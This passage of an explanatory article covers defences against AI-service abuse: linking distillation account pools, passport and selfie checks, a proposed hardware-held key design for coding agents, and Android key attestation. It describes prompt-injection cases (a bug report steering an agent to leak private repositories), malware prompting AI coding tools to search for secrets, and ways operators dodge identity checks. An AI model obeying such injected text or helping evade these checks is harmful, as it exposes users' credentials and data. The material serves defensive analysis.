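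Banning a whole pool of accounts is still better than banning them one at a time, because the operator has to replace thousands together and loses service if it has no spares. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts and then act against all of them. It has few other penalties to use against a company in China. Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in June, in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, that US export controls did not cover this kind of distillation.

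### Finding the accounts that belong together

Before a service can ban a pool of accounts, it has to recognize that they are connected. A single account in these campaigns might look normal. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which many honest customers might want. The prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

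Payment methods and timing can also link accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns. Anthropic interpreted the traffic as load balancing, in which a program divides a large job among many accounts so that it runs faster and no single account attracts attention. Dividing the job this way also gives the accounts similar timing, which can link them.

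Investigators can combine links to connect accounts that have nothing in common. Suppose account A pays with the same card as account B, and B sends almost the same prompts as account C at the same moments. B then connects A to C. Repeating this over millions of accounts produces clusters, and an investigator can ask what sort of organisation would produce each one. A cluster may be innocent, because an honest operator running thousands of copies of its agent will also have one payment method, similar prompts and bursts of simultaneous traffic. But that operator would normally have a contract in its own name and no reason to spread its work across unrelated consumer accounts.

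Operators can remove many of these links. Alibaba's first pool used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. Moonshot's campaign used several types of account, and Anthropic found it harder to recognise as a single operation.

Prompts are an even less reliable clue when real people write them. In September Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had secretly forwarded requests from users of its Kimi models to Claude and passed off Claude's replies as Kimi's, sending almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days. Because these requests came from people with their own tasks, they would largely lack the repetition that gives away an ordinary distillation campaign.

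Companies can find more links by sharing information. An operator banned from Claude may use the same card or server to open accounts with another model provider. Without shared information, that provider would have to discover the pool of accounts on its own. Anthropic passes technical indicators to other AI labs, cloud companies and the authorities, and it received some of the confirmation for its February attributions through similar sharing. But the shared data can include innocent customers, and one company's mistaken suspicion could lead others to suspect them too. This sharing is also a form of the linking between services that worries Flanagan.

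Some of Anthropic's defences don't depend on identity. Claude now gives a summary of its internal reasoning instead of the full text, which makes a stolen transcript less useful for training. With the Fable 5.1 model, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from changing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to extract the reasoning. Measures like these reduce *v*, the amount an account earns, and work equally well against one account or 20,000. The restriction on new accounts also makes a replacement account worth less than the banned one.

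### Checking passports and faces

Anthropic has also tried to make accounts harder to get by asking some users for identity documents. It began with what it called a "small number of cases", according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. By September it could require a check when its systems detected signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country. Users who don't pass lose their accounts. Anthropic also presents the check as a way for users flagged for fraud to appeal instead of being blocked at once, according to VOI's *Claude Can Ask for Official Identity*, which draws on a TechCrunch report.

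Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* sets out the procedure. The user photographs an original passport, driving licence or national identity card. Scans, photocopies and digital IDs don't count. The user may also have to take a live selfie, which the verification company Persona compares with the photo on the document. Persona also tests for liveness, which means checking that a real person, not a picture, is in front of the camera. Someone verifying on behalf of an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Persona keeps the images, and Anthropic can look at them when necessary, such as to decide an appeal.

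A successful check shows that the holder of a genuine document took part, but not who will use the account the next day. To count customers, the service must also keep a record of the documents it has seen. If it refuses a second account on the same passport, each additional account requires another person, much as scarce hardware requires another device for each additional identity.

Checking only suspicious accounts spares most users from handing over a passport, but it also misses any operator whose accounts aren't detected as suspicious.

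### Suspensions after a successful check

Some people have passed the check and then lost their accounts. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected complaints in October from users who had submitted Russian documents. One was a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is available. According to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), this user was suspended without explanation immediately after the check and two days after a subscription payment. Users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia described similar experiences.

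Nobody has established that nationality was the reason. Anthropic's published rules don't list Russian citizenship as grounds for suspension. A user in Georgia shared an unauthenticated message that cited "a large number of signals" of policy violations. Reports about Chinese passports are mixed. Some users said their accounts closed after the check and others said they could still use Claude, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026).

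The way Anthropic picks people for checks makes the complaints hard to interpret. If it mostly checks accounts its systems already suspect, it will close many of them soon afterwards, whatever passport the user holds. The mixed reports about Chinese passports count against a simple automatic rule, but they would fit a system that treats the issuing country as one of several signs that a user lives in an unsupported place.

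Using a passport to decide eligibility would be a mistake, because a passport shows citizenship, while Anthropic's policy from 12 November makes eligibility depend on where users are and who owns their company. A passport check would wrongly exclude the subscriber in New Zealand and admit someone in Moscow with a second passport from a supported country. A service that wants to know where its customers live needs other evidence, such as a recent bill or a residence permit, and will then hold even more personal information about them.

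### Accounts in other people's names

An operator can pass an identity check that requires a genuine document and a matching face by paying someone to supply both. *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026), published on the Russian site SecurityLab, summarises reports of such a market in Indonesia. The Indonesian outlet Tirto.id described a viral post on the Chinese social network RedNote by a user who claimed to have ridden 1,500 kilometres by motorcycle from Bali to Sumatra. The user supposedly offered villagers there cash to go through the identity check in person, in order to resell the accounts.

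The Hong Kong outlet HK01 then found advertisements for Claude accounts registered to Indonesians, at 350 to 2,400 yuan depending on the subscription plan. The sellers did not guarantee that the accounts would keep working. Nobody has independently confirmed a completed sale connected with the viral post, so these are only asking prices.

Forgery seems to be the less attractive alternative. Members of Chinese-language forums discuss services that generate fake documents with AI, but they complain about the quality and warn that the people running these services may be collecting customers' photos. Persona analyzed more than 27 million selfies, across many industries, that it had rejected as fraudulent in the first half of 2026. In 86.2% of cases someone had presented a fake image or other imitation to the camera, and 76.5% of the attempts involved no AI-generated images. These figures cover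 only the fraud that Persona caught, so they don't measure the use of hired people, who have real faces and passports and give Persona nothing false to detect.

To catch them, a service would need to notice that the person using the account is not the person who passed the check. It could ask for another selfie a month later, and the seller would have to find the same villager again. This would raise the price, but it would also annoy honest users and interrupt people like Dana, whose agents are supposed to work without them. In September Persona introduced a way to re-examine completed checks that look suspicious, but whether Anthropic uses it, and how well it identifies hired people, is unknown.

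### The price of 24,000 identities

The advertised prices allow a rough estimate of what February's 24,000 accounts would cost if every one needed a hired person:

- at the lowest price: 24,000 × 350 yuan = 8.4 million yuan, or about $1.2 million
- at the highest price: 24,000 × 2,400 yuan = 57.6 million yuan, or about $8.2 million

The dollar figures assume seven yuan to the dollar. At 670 exchanges per account, this comes to between 7 and 51 cents per exchange.

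These prices include a subscription, which the operator would have to pay for anyway, so the identity itself costs less. Even the cheapest account comes with a verified person, so hiring that person presumably costs less than 350 yuan, unless sellers are making a loss. The total cost would be lower still if Anthropic checked only some of the accounts. If it demanded documents from one in ten, the operator would need to hire 2,400 people, for up to 840,000 yuan ($120,000).

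Other considerations raise the estimate. The price of one account is a poor guide to the price of 24,000, because a seller who rides from village to village will run out of willing people nearby and may attract the police. Bans also raise the cost, because if Anthropic closes each account after half as many exchanges, the operator needs twice as many identities to collect the same data. An identity check makes bans more effective because the operator has to pay for a new person each time, not just a new email address.

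Even $8 million may be a reasonable price for a large AI company that would otherwise have to develop the same abilities itself. The check would do much more for the shop that sells Dana her running shoes. A reseller who has to pay around $50 for each extra customer will lose money on any pair that resells for less than $50 above the shop price, but he will still buy if the markup is $200. The same check would end most abuse of a free trial worth $10, although many honest customers would also refuse to show a passport for it. The seller can also spread the travel costs over four sales by having the same villager open accounts with a shop, a bank and two AI companies in one afternoon.

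Identity checks at registration offer no protection when someone steals a real customer's credentials. Proxy services often use API keys taken from legitimate companies. In one of the September cases, criminals who had broken into a company's software suppliers found an API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Even if Anthropic had asked the key's rightful owner for a passport, a registration number and a selfie, the owner would have passed, and the criminals could still have used the key because it was a bearer token.

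## Hardware-held keys for coding agents: the Agent Authenticator

The criminals could use that stolen API key because it works from any computer that has a copy. Coding agents handle many such keys because they change source code, run tests and often publish the result for others to download, and most of these steps need access to somebody's account. In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) proposes giving each agent its own keys, held in a chip that does not release them.

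Suppose Dana also maintains a small package (reusable code that other programs include) that converts shoe sizes between countries. Her coding agent does most of the work. The source code is on the code host GitHub, and Dana publishes each new version on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages.

### Copied keys and approved logins

The quickest way for Dana to give the agent access is to copy a key. She generates a GitHub personal access token, which is an API key with some or all of her permissions, and pastes it into a configuration file or the chat. The agent can then do whatever the token permits for as long as the token is valid.

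The key also stays wherever she pasted it. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) reports that the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf kept conversation logs in files that every user account on the computer could read. A community-made connector for the design program Figma let users enter their key through the chat, then also saved it in a configuration file.

With OAuth delegation, the user instead approves limited access in a browser, and the agent receives a token made for that purpose. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, uses OAuth for tool servers on the web. Suppose Dana's agent needs to read bug reports at tracker.example. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specification, the login goes like this:

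1. The agent's client program sends a request without a token. The tool server refuses it and points to a file that names its authorization server, which handles logins. The refusal can also list the permissions the client needs.
2. The client fetches that file, and then a second one in which the authorization server lists its login addresses. As the Agentic AI Foundation points out in a guide to the process, nobody has to enter these by hand.
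3. The client identifies itself, for example with a web address where the authorization server can read a description of it.
4. The client picks a random secret *v* and computes *c* = SHA-256(*v*), a fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly work back to *v*. It opens Dana's browser at the authorization server and passes along *c*, the permissions it wants and the address tracker.example.
5. Dana logs in and approves the request. The authorization server sends a one-time code to the client through the browser.
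6. The client sends the code and *v* to the authorization server, which checks that SHA-256(*v*) equals *c* and returns an access token.
7. The client includes the token in every request to tracker.example, which checks that the token names it as the recipient and permits the request.

A malicious program that intercepts the one-time code on its way through the browser can't exchange it for a token, because the exchange requires the secret *v* and the program has seen at most *c*.

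The agent never receives Dana's password during this login, and the token lets it read bug reports but not close them. If the agent later needs to close one, the tool server specifies the missing permission and the client sends Dana back to her browser to approve it.

The client normally still ends up with a bearer token, so the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends access tokens that expire quickly. A client may also hold a refresh token, a longer-lasting secret for obtaining new access tokens. The authorization server must replace the refresh token at each use for clients like Dana's.

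Many tool servers don't use this login. Support for it is optional, and under the Model Context Protocol specification, tool servers that run on the user's own computer should take credentials from their environment instead. In practice, the credential is often an API key in a settings file.

In *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025), a researcher at the security company Astrix, found that 53% of tool servers relied on static keys, meaning API keys or access tokens that rarely change, and only 8.5% used OAuth as of October 2025. Ganesan repeats these figures as findings about 5,205 servers. But Astrix collected 5,205 code repositories, and about 30% of them did not contain a real server, leaving roughly 3,600.

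Astrix had a language model read each repository's README and didn't inspect the servers' code either. The model couldn't tell what kind of credential 26.4% of the servers used. OAuth's share would be only about 35% even if all of those servers used it. The survey is over a year old, and Astrix sells products for managing such keys, but its estimate would have to be far off for OAuth to have been the norm.

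### The Nx theft and the Shai-Hulud worm

In August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, on npm. The malware searched computers that installed it for tokens and keys, and posted what it found in new public GitHub repositories. Ganesan reports that 2,349 credentials were stolen from 1,079 developer machines. Both numbers come from GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025), which counted 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of those repositories. In its summary, GitGuardian counts each repository as one machine, which is correct only if each affected machine produced one repository containing a secret.

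About half the secrets still worked when GitGuardian checked. The most common type was a GitHub OAuth key, which GitGuardian links to Nx's own GitHub app, so the theft also included keys that people hadn't pasted into files. The next day, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public, by GitGuardian's count. These exposed another 82,901 secrets, 11,168 of them valid.

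The malware also tried to get AI coding tools on the victims' machines to search for secrets. It targeted such tools on 366 machines, but they wrote the list it asked for on only 95. Some of the tools explicitly refused. This was lucky but offered little protection, because the malware could also search the files itself.

In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud stole developers' credentials, automatically logged in to npm as them, and published infected versions of their other packages. Anyone who installed one of those versions could become the next victim. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reports that the worm compromised over 500 packages, citing the security companies StepSecurity and Socket.

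Ganesan cites a later outbreak, described in Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026). On 4 August 2026 Elastic found a new version of the worm in packages by the maintainer of keyv, a data-storage library with over 600 million downloads in the previous month. Microsoft counted more than 400 affected packages from otherwise unrelated publishers. This version looked for npm tokens that could publish without a second login step. It also used stolen GitHub credentials to add files to projects' Claude and Visual Studio Code settings, so that opening an infected project in either program could restart the malware.

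### From passkeys to agent keys

People can already log in with passkeys, which resist copying and fake sites. A passkey is a key pair that a phone or laptop creates for one website. At login, the site sends a challenge, the user unlocks the device with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the challenge together with the site's address, which the browser supplies. If a phishing email sends Dana to githud.example, her browser supplies that address, her phone finds no passkey for it, and the login fails even though Dana was fooled.

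An agent can't use a passkey on its own because every login needs a human gesture. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator still uses a separate key for each site, but requires the gesture only at registration and for a few risky actions.

The design divides the software on Dana's laptop into three parts. The agent is the program driven by the language model and everything that program starts, all of which the design treats as untrusted. The runtime launches the agent and handles its network connections. The authenticator, a background program with separate permissions, keeps the keys in secure hardware, such as a TPM or Apple's Secure Enclave, and decides whether to sign.

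To register the agent with npm, the runtime asks npm for a nonce. The authenticator has the chip create a key pair for use with npm only, and produces an attestation tied to the nonce. It then shows Dana a draft mandate, a statement of what the agent may do with the key. For her shoe-size package it might read:

```
Agent key:              fingerprint 7f3a...
Key protection:         level 2 or higher
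Service:                npm
Allowed actions:        read package data; publish shoe-sizes
Ask Dana each time:     publish
May pass tasks on:      no
Expires:                18 December
```

Dana signs the mandate with her ordinary passkey. Her phone needs no new software, because the authenticator uses the mandate's hash as the challenge in a normal passkey login. npm checks the attestation, the mandate and Dana's signature, and stores the agent's public key under her account. It can later cancel that key without affecting Dana's own login.

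This shows who is responsible more clearly than a shared token would, because npm can distinguish the agent's actions from Dana's and has her signature on what she allowed. It doesn't verify Dana's identity any further than npm did when she opened the account.

### Signing a request

When the agent wants to do something on npm, the authenticator first checks the mandate. If the mandate allows the action, the chip signs a record *D*:

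*D* = (service, web origin, challenge, key identifier, mandate hash, protection level, counter, action, flags)

*s* = Sign(agent's npm key, *D*)

The runtime reads the web origin, essentially the site's address, from the live encrypted connection. This matters because people can trick a language model. Suppose a bug report contains hidden text telling the agent to log in at npm-login.example. The model may mistake the site for npm, but the runtime reports the real address, and the authenticator has no key for it.

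DPoP, the standard for proving possession of a key, also puts the address into each signed record. But if the model's process fills in the address, an attacker could get that process to sign a record for the real npm and send that record to the fake one.

The counter increases with every signature, and npm cancels the key if a number fails to go up. If someone cloned the key when the counter stood at 40, both copies would sign their next request with 41, and npm would notice the repeat. A thief could instead skip ahead to 1,000. npm would accept that request and then cancel the key when Dana's agent sent 41, so the counter can reveal a clone only after the thief has used it. The counter could also cause false alarms if an honest agent sends several requests at once and they arrive out of order.

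The mandate requires fresh approval for publishing. The authenticator sends a summary to Dana's phone, such as "publish shoe-sizes 2.1.4", and if she agrees, her passkey signs the hash of *D*. Since *D* contains the action and a single-use challenge, nobody can reuse her approval for another release. Dana can approve from a different location than the machine running the agent.

After these checks, npm uses DPoP to issue a short-lived access token bound to the agent's public key. As Fett and colleagues describe, the service later refuses any request signed with a different key.

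The authenticator also logs every action it signs or refuses. Each log entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an entry later breaks the chain. Each signed request also carries the latest fingerprint to the service. An administrator on the laptop can stop the authenticator, but this leaves a detectable gap. If something goes wrong, Dana and npm can determine which agent key acted and under whose mandate.

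If the agent hands work to a second agent, the second gets its own key and a mandate that must be narrower than the first agent's. If every agent in the chain used the same system, this would give a service evidence for the chain of permission that Otsuka and colleagues found missing from deployed protocols.

### Four levels of key protection

npm can't be expected to understand the attestation format of every chip maker. Ganesan therefore has a verifier translate the evidence into one of four assurance levels, and services write their rules in terms of those levels. npm might require AL2 plus human approval for publishing and accept AL0 for reading public data.

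| Level | Where the key is | Examples | What malware on the machine could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | In ordinary software | A key in a file | Copy the key |
| AL1 | In the operating system's key store, without separate hardware; also covers agents with only a cloud provider's identity for the program | A software key store | Copy the key if it gets past the operating system |
| AL2 | In secure hardware, with the agent outside it | TPM 2.0, Apple's Secure Enclave, Android StrongBox | Ask for signatures, but not copy the key |
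| AL3 | In a trusted execution environment that also isolates the agent's code | AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX, AWS Nitro | Neither, unless it gets into the isolated environment |

Dana's laptop would typically reach AL2, and a cloud agent on suitable servers could reach AL3. A level is only as reliable as the attestation behind it, which attackers have forged or borrowed on phones and broken on servers. The level also doesn't limit how many agents share one chip.

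AL3 describes only how well the hardware protects the key and the code, not how trustworthy the agent is. For example, an isolated agent can still delete the wrong files if its prompt is badly written.

### What each credential prevents

The table compares four kinds of credential that Dana's agent might use. The last column assumes a design like Ganesan's.

| Event | API key | OAuth bearer token | Token bound to a software key | Token bound to a hardware-held key |
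|---|---|---|---|---|
| A file leaks | The thief can use the key until Dana cancels it | The thief can use the token until it expires, or longer with a refresh token | The token is useless unless the private key leaks too | The token is useless because the private key is in the chip |
| Someone replays a message | The message contains the key, so new requests work too | Same, until the token expires | The signature fits one address and a short period, and the service can block repeats | Same as for a software key |
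| The agent contacts a fake site | The site gets a working key if the agent sends it | The site gets a working token if the agent sends one meant for the real site | The signature names the fake address, so the real site refuses it | Same, and the authenticator has no key for the fake site |
| Malware runs on the host | It copies the key and uses it anywhere | It copies the tokens and uses them anywhere | It can usually copy the token and the private key | It can't copy the key but may get signatures while it is on the machine |
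| Someone manipulates the agent | The agent can misuse or reveal the key | The agent can misuse or reveal the token | The agent can misuse the key, and reveal it if it can read the file | The agent can misuse the key but can't reveal it |

Binding the token to a key provides most of the protection against replayed messages and fake sites, and ordinary software can already do this. The chip helps mainly when an attacker gains access to files on the machine. The Nx and Shai-Hulud attacks stole credentials this way, so the extra protection would have helped their victims a great deal.

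In the last two rows, an attacker can use malware or a manipulated agent to misuse the genuine key without copying it. The service still receives a correct signature from the right chip.

### Misusing a genuine identity in place

Something similar happened in May 2026 to TanStack, a group of widely used JavaScript packages. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that attackers published malicious versions without stealing an npm token. TanStack used trusted publishing, in which an automated build service proves its identity to npm at each release and gets temporary permission to publish.

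The attackers submitted a harmless-looking code change. A badly configured check ran their code, which left malicious files in a cache that the release process also used. When the maintainers merged unrelated changes, the release process loaded those files, and the malware obtained publishing tokens under TanStack's genuine identity. It published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. Outsiders noticed within about 20 minutes, partly because the malware had accidentally broken some tests.

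A hardware-held key on the build server would probably have made little difference, because the malware ran inside the job that was allowed to publish. The August version of Shai-Hulud could use the same route. Microsoft notes that packages published this way can carry valid provenance, a signed record of where and how they were built.

Ganesan describes two defences against malware on the host. In the first, the authenticator signs only for processes it launched. Ganesan concedes that this is a software check, that many desktop systems can't reliably tell which program is requesting a signature, and that an attacker with administrator rights can defeat the check.

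The check has a more basic problem with coding agents, which often install packages themselves. The Shai-Hulud malware typically starts during installation, so a malicious installation script would be a descendant of the agent and would pass the check. Only the mandate and Dana's approval would then protect her package from the script.

Human approval is the better defence. During the first Shai-Hulud outbreak, the security researcher Nicholas Weaver told Krebs on Security (2025) that npm should require explicit human consent for every publication, using a second login step that resists phishing. He called fully automated publishing "a proven recipe for disaster". If npm required this consent, a worm on Dana's laptop would have to send a request to her phone for every package it tried to publish, and she would probably question a release she hadn't expected from her agent.

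Approval works less well against malware that waits for a planned release. If it alters the files just before Dana publishes, she sees the "publish shoe-sizes 2.1.4" request she expected on her phone and approves it. To notice the change, she would have to compare the finished package with its source code, which few people do on a phone. Projects that publish dozens of packages at once would also generate many requests, raising the risk NIST warns about, that people click "allow" without reading. Ganesan limits approvals to the actions listed in the mandate but acknowledges that only user studies can show whether people review them carefully.

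A manipulated agent is harder to stop than malware when the attacker stays within the mandate. Ganesan describes a 2025 incident in which a malicious bug report on GitHub led an agent to copy material from private repositories into a public one. A mandate that named only the public repository would have stopped this. But if Dana's agent has a mandate to work on both a private project and a public one, it can read the first and write to the second, so the authenticator would sign both steps of such an attack.

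### A design without measurements

Nobody has built a complete Agent Authenticator. Ganesan, an independent researcher, published the design with an informal security analysis but no results on speed, ease of use or resistance to attack. The next steps would be to build working versions for Linux, macOS and a cloud server with a trusted execution environment, and then to formally prove the main security properties.

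Ganesan predicts, by reasoning about five past incidents, that the design would have blocked three, including Nx and Shai-Hulud, and contained the other two. For Nx, Ganesan argues that the malware would have found no credentials on disk. That would be true only if Dana had moved every service she uses to the new system and deleted all her old keys. This will be hard to do, and malware could still steal a single forgotten GitHub token from a settings file.

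Ganesan tries to make the move easier by fitting the authenticator into systems that services already run, such as MCP logins, Git and trusted publishing. For services that support none of these, the authenticator could fetch an old-style bearer token and use it without showing it to the model. It would record such actions at AL1 or lower because they still rely on a bearer token. This is a sensible compromise, but a developer could run the full system for years and still have some credentials that thieves can copy.

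### Evidence from a simulation

The closest experimental evidence comes from *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026), which describes a system for agents from different organisations that request data from one another. Like Ganesan's authenticator, the system runs its security checks in ordinary code outside the language model, so that nobody can change the result through persuasion.

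ATI has four checks that can block a request:

- **Identity:** the request must have a valid signature.
- **Trust:** an approved organisation must have issued the agent's certificate.
- **Attestation:** the agent's model, tools and standing instructions must match an approved list.
- **Policy:** each attempt to read or change a record must follow fixed rules.

A fifth part logs the permitted actions and blocks nothing.

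Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations with five agents each, doing university work such as admissions and financial aid. They used two of the organisations for the attack tests. They wrote 14 attacks and ran each with five wordings on five language models, three times per combination, for up to 75 trials per attack. They began with no checks, then added checks one at a time. They used five language models to classify each transcript and took the majority result on whether the attack had been stopped.

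With all four checks on, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84%. The average hides large differences:

| Attack | Stopped with no checks | Stopped with all four |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider without credentials asks for a student's grades | 20% | 100% |
| Someone secretly replaces the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone resubmits an approval already processed | 15% | 75% |
| One organisation tells another to change its own records | 15% | 71% |
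| Hidden instructions in notes tell the agent to output a particular text | 51% | 52% |
| A request combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

Attacks covered by a definite rule nearly always failed. The two with block rates in the seventies sometimes got through because a rule applies only when the agent makes the exact call it covers, and some models left out the transaction number that the replay rule checks. The block rate for prompt injection stayed at about 52% throughout. Only the model's own refusal stopped it, and refusal rates ranged from zero on two models to 93% on another.

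The overall figure depends on which attacks the researchers chose and weights them equally. For eight of the 14, one of the checks catches the attack all or almost all of the time. An organisation that mainly faces prompt injection would see hardly any of the improvement from 43% to 84%.

A mandate could still help against prompt injection, despite the flat result in this test. The injected instructions asked the agent to output some text, which breaks no rule about records. If they had asked it to change another organisation's records, the policy check could have blocked the change. This fits Ganesan's design, in which a mandate limits what a manipulated agent can do but doesn't stop the manipulation.

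The checks did little to disrupt ordinary tasks. The agents completed 91% of them without the checks and 92% with them, and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request. Dana would not notice that delay. ATI has no human approval step, however, so the test did not measure the more noticeable delay of reaching for her phone.

Several weaknesses make the exact percentages uncertain. For three of the attacks, Nguyen and Husain ran only the baseline and the check that should stop the attack, and inferred the other results from how the checks work. Without those three attacks, the improvement is from 40% to 80%. Some early trials may have been scored on empty replies after a model hit its usage limit, and four of the five judges were also models under test. The tested models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are small and old by late 2026, so current models may refuse more or fewer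 of these attacks.

The most important gap for Ganesan's proposal is that the simulation used no hardware-held keys. Everything ran in one program, which both created and checked each signature. Nguyen and Husain therefore couldn't test their argument that a thief with a copied certificate but no private key would fail. They have also released ATI as a package for real use, in which the calling agent's own computer reports which model it is running. A compromised computer can report the approved model while running another. Nguyen and Husain suggest fixing this with hardware attestation but haven't built it.

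## Leaked keys and borrowed phones: Android key attestation

Android phones are the largest trial of hardware attestation so far. They have supported attestation since Android 7.0, and manufacturers have had to install an attestation key in every device that ships with Android 8.0 or later (Barnes and Willden, 2019, *Trust but verify attestation with revocation*). Some of the keys have since leaked, and attackers can pass a service's challenge to a clean phone and use that phone's answer.

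Suppose the shoe shop sells limited releases only through its Android app, and Dana's agent runs on her phone and operates the app. When the agent opens her account, the app creates a key pair in the phone. The shop wants proof that the private key is in a real, unmodified phone.

### What the phone signs

The shop sends a challenge, and the phone returns a signed certificate for the new public key. The Android Open Source Project's *Key and ID attestation* lists what such a certificate can contain:

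| Field | Contents | What the shop learns |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | The number the shop sent | The certificate is new |
| Security level | Software, trusted environment or StrongBox | Where the private key is |
| Bootloader lock | Locked or unlocked | Whether someone could have replaced the operating system |
| Boot state | Verified, self-signed, unverified or failed | Whose system the phone started |
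| System version and patch level | For example, Android 16 with the August update | Which known flaws the phone may still have |
| App identity | The app's name and a fingerprint of its developer's certificate | Which app may use the key |
| Conditions of use | For example, a fingerprint scan for every signature | Whether the key works without a person |

The bootloader is the program that starts the operating system. When locked, it starts only a system with an approved signature. "Verified" means the signature comes from the manufacturer's key, and "self-signed" means it comes from a key the phone's owner installed.

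A trusted environment is an isolated part of the main processor, while StrongBox is a separate security chip. The Android Open Source Project rates both as highly resistant to remote attacks, but it rates the trusted environment as only moderately resistant to someone with physical access. Ganesan would place a StrongBox key at level AL2.

The app's identity is less reliable than the other fields because it comes from the operating system. The shop can trust it only if the boot state is good.

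The certificate describes the phone's state when the phone created the key. If someone unlocks the bootloader later, the key stops working, but the certificate stays the same even if malware infects Dana's phone next month. The certificate also doesn't show whether Dana or her agent is tapping the buttons.

### The shop's checks

Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* warns services to check certificates on their own servers, because a compromised phone could fake the result of a check it ran itself. Combined with the checklist in A-SIT Plus' *Android Attestation Deep Dive*, by a company that makes software for this purpose, the procedure is roughly:

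1. Verify every signature in the chain of certificates, up to a root key that Google has published.
2. Look up every certificate in Google's list of revoked keys.
3. Read the attestation details nearest the root and ignore any further down the chain, which an attacker could have added.
4. Compare the challenge with the one the shop sent, and refuse it if it has been used before.
5. Require a locked bootloader, a verified boot state and a recent enough patch level.
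6. Compare the app's name and its developer's certificate with the shop's own. The name alone isn't enough.
7. Confirm that the key is in secure hardware and has the right conditions of use.

The root key in step 1 matters because some old phones produce attestations in software and sign them with a key that appears in Android's public source code, so anyone can produce the same signature.

If every check passes, the shop knows that the private key has the listed properties and is in hardware Google believes to be secure.

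### Play Integrity verdicts

Developers who don't want to do all this can use Google's Play Integrity service. Google's servers collect evidence from the phone and return a signed verdict, which the app passes to the shop. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* describes three levels for phones, which the company tightened in May 2025:

| Verdict | What the phone needs |
|---|---|
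| Basic | Key attestation, even if the bootloader is unlocked |
| Device | A locked bootloader and a manufacturer's system that Google has certified |
| Strong | The same, plus security updates from the past year for all parts of the system |

The basic, device and strong verdicts now all depend on key attestation. Google expected the update requirement to reduce strong verdicts by about 14.5%, and the other changes to reduce basic and device verdicts by about 0.4% each. The shop can choose which level to require. If it requires a strong verdict for the limited release, it will turn away honest customers whose phone makers no longer send updates.

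GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, objects that Play Integrity shuts out secure systems that Google hasn't licensed. A shop that checks key attestation itself could accept the self-signed boot state and compare the signing key with a list that GrapheneOS publishes. The project has an obvious interest in this, but its technical point is right, because the attestation identifies the running system and Google's certification is only one way to decide whether that system is acceptable.

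A service can also use key attestation and Play Integrity together. *I-HITL* (2026), a design for keeping a human in control of approvals, ties the attestation and the Play Integrity verdict to the same challenge, so that nobody can combine a key from one session with a verdict from another.

### Keys that left the factory

In the original system, Google supplied attestation keys and manufacturers installed them in the factory. Many phones shared each key, because a unique key would have let every app track the phone's owner.

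A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains how some of these keys leaked. Manufacturers often stored a phone's attestation key in an encrypted file that only that phone's secure hardware could open. But some manufacturers or suppliers used unencrypted files, which are meant for testing and which Google forbids in phones for sale. Google can't fully automate checks for unencrypted files, so it relies partly on audits and manufacturers' assurances.

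Someone with a copy of such a key can produce a valid attestation for a device that doesn't qualify for one. The signatures are correct and the chain ends at Google's root, so only the revocation list in step 2 will reveal the problem. A leaked key also removes scarcity, because a reseller could use it to register five hundred accounts that appear to be on genuine phones without buying any.

Google has published the revocation list since 2019. Each entry marks a key as permanently revoked or temporarily suspended, and can give a reason such as a software flaw. Because phones share keys, revoking a leaked key also affects honest owners. If 50,000 phones share the key and a hundred impostors are using it, revoking it stops the impostors but also makes the 50,000 genuine phones fail the check.

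### How long a leaked key keeps working

Google says it typically revokes a leaked key within several days of discovering it. It may take longer if many phones are affected, or if it can safely give those phones new keys first. A-SIT Plus cites community reports that keys sold in online marketplaces often last a few days to a couple of weeks. Many offers are scams because Google has already revoked the key.

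Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) claims that the company sees maliciously used keys two months earlier on average. Licel sells this information, and its figure may still be compatible with Google's, which counts only from the day of discovery. The shop's total exposure is:

time until Google discovers the leak + time until Google revokes the key + time until the shop updates its copy of the list

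If the three periods lasted, for example, 50 days, 5 days and 1 day, the key would work for 56 days even though Google acted within a week. A thief who uses the key sparingly can lengthen the first period, which is usually the hardest to measure.

A limited release may sell out in minutes, long before Google revokes a leaked key. But the shop could check the revocation list again before it ships the shoes, and hold any order whose key now appears there.

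A-SIT Plus argues that leaked keys have little effect on most services. Criminals who spread malware to strangers' phones would need a steady supply of fresh keys, and phishing is cheaper. The keys are more useful to people who want their own modified phones to pass a check. The reseller is in this second group because he controls all the devices he uses, so leaked keys are a problem for the shop.

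### Certificates that last two months

Google's remedy is remote key provisioning, in which phones get short-lived attestation certificates over the internet. Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, describes the process:

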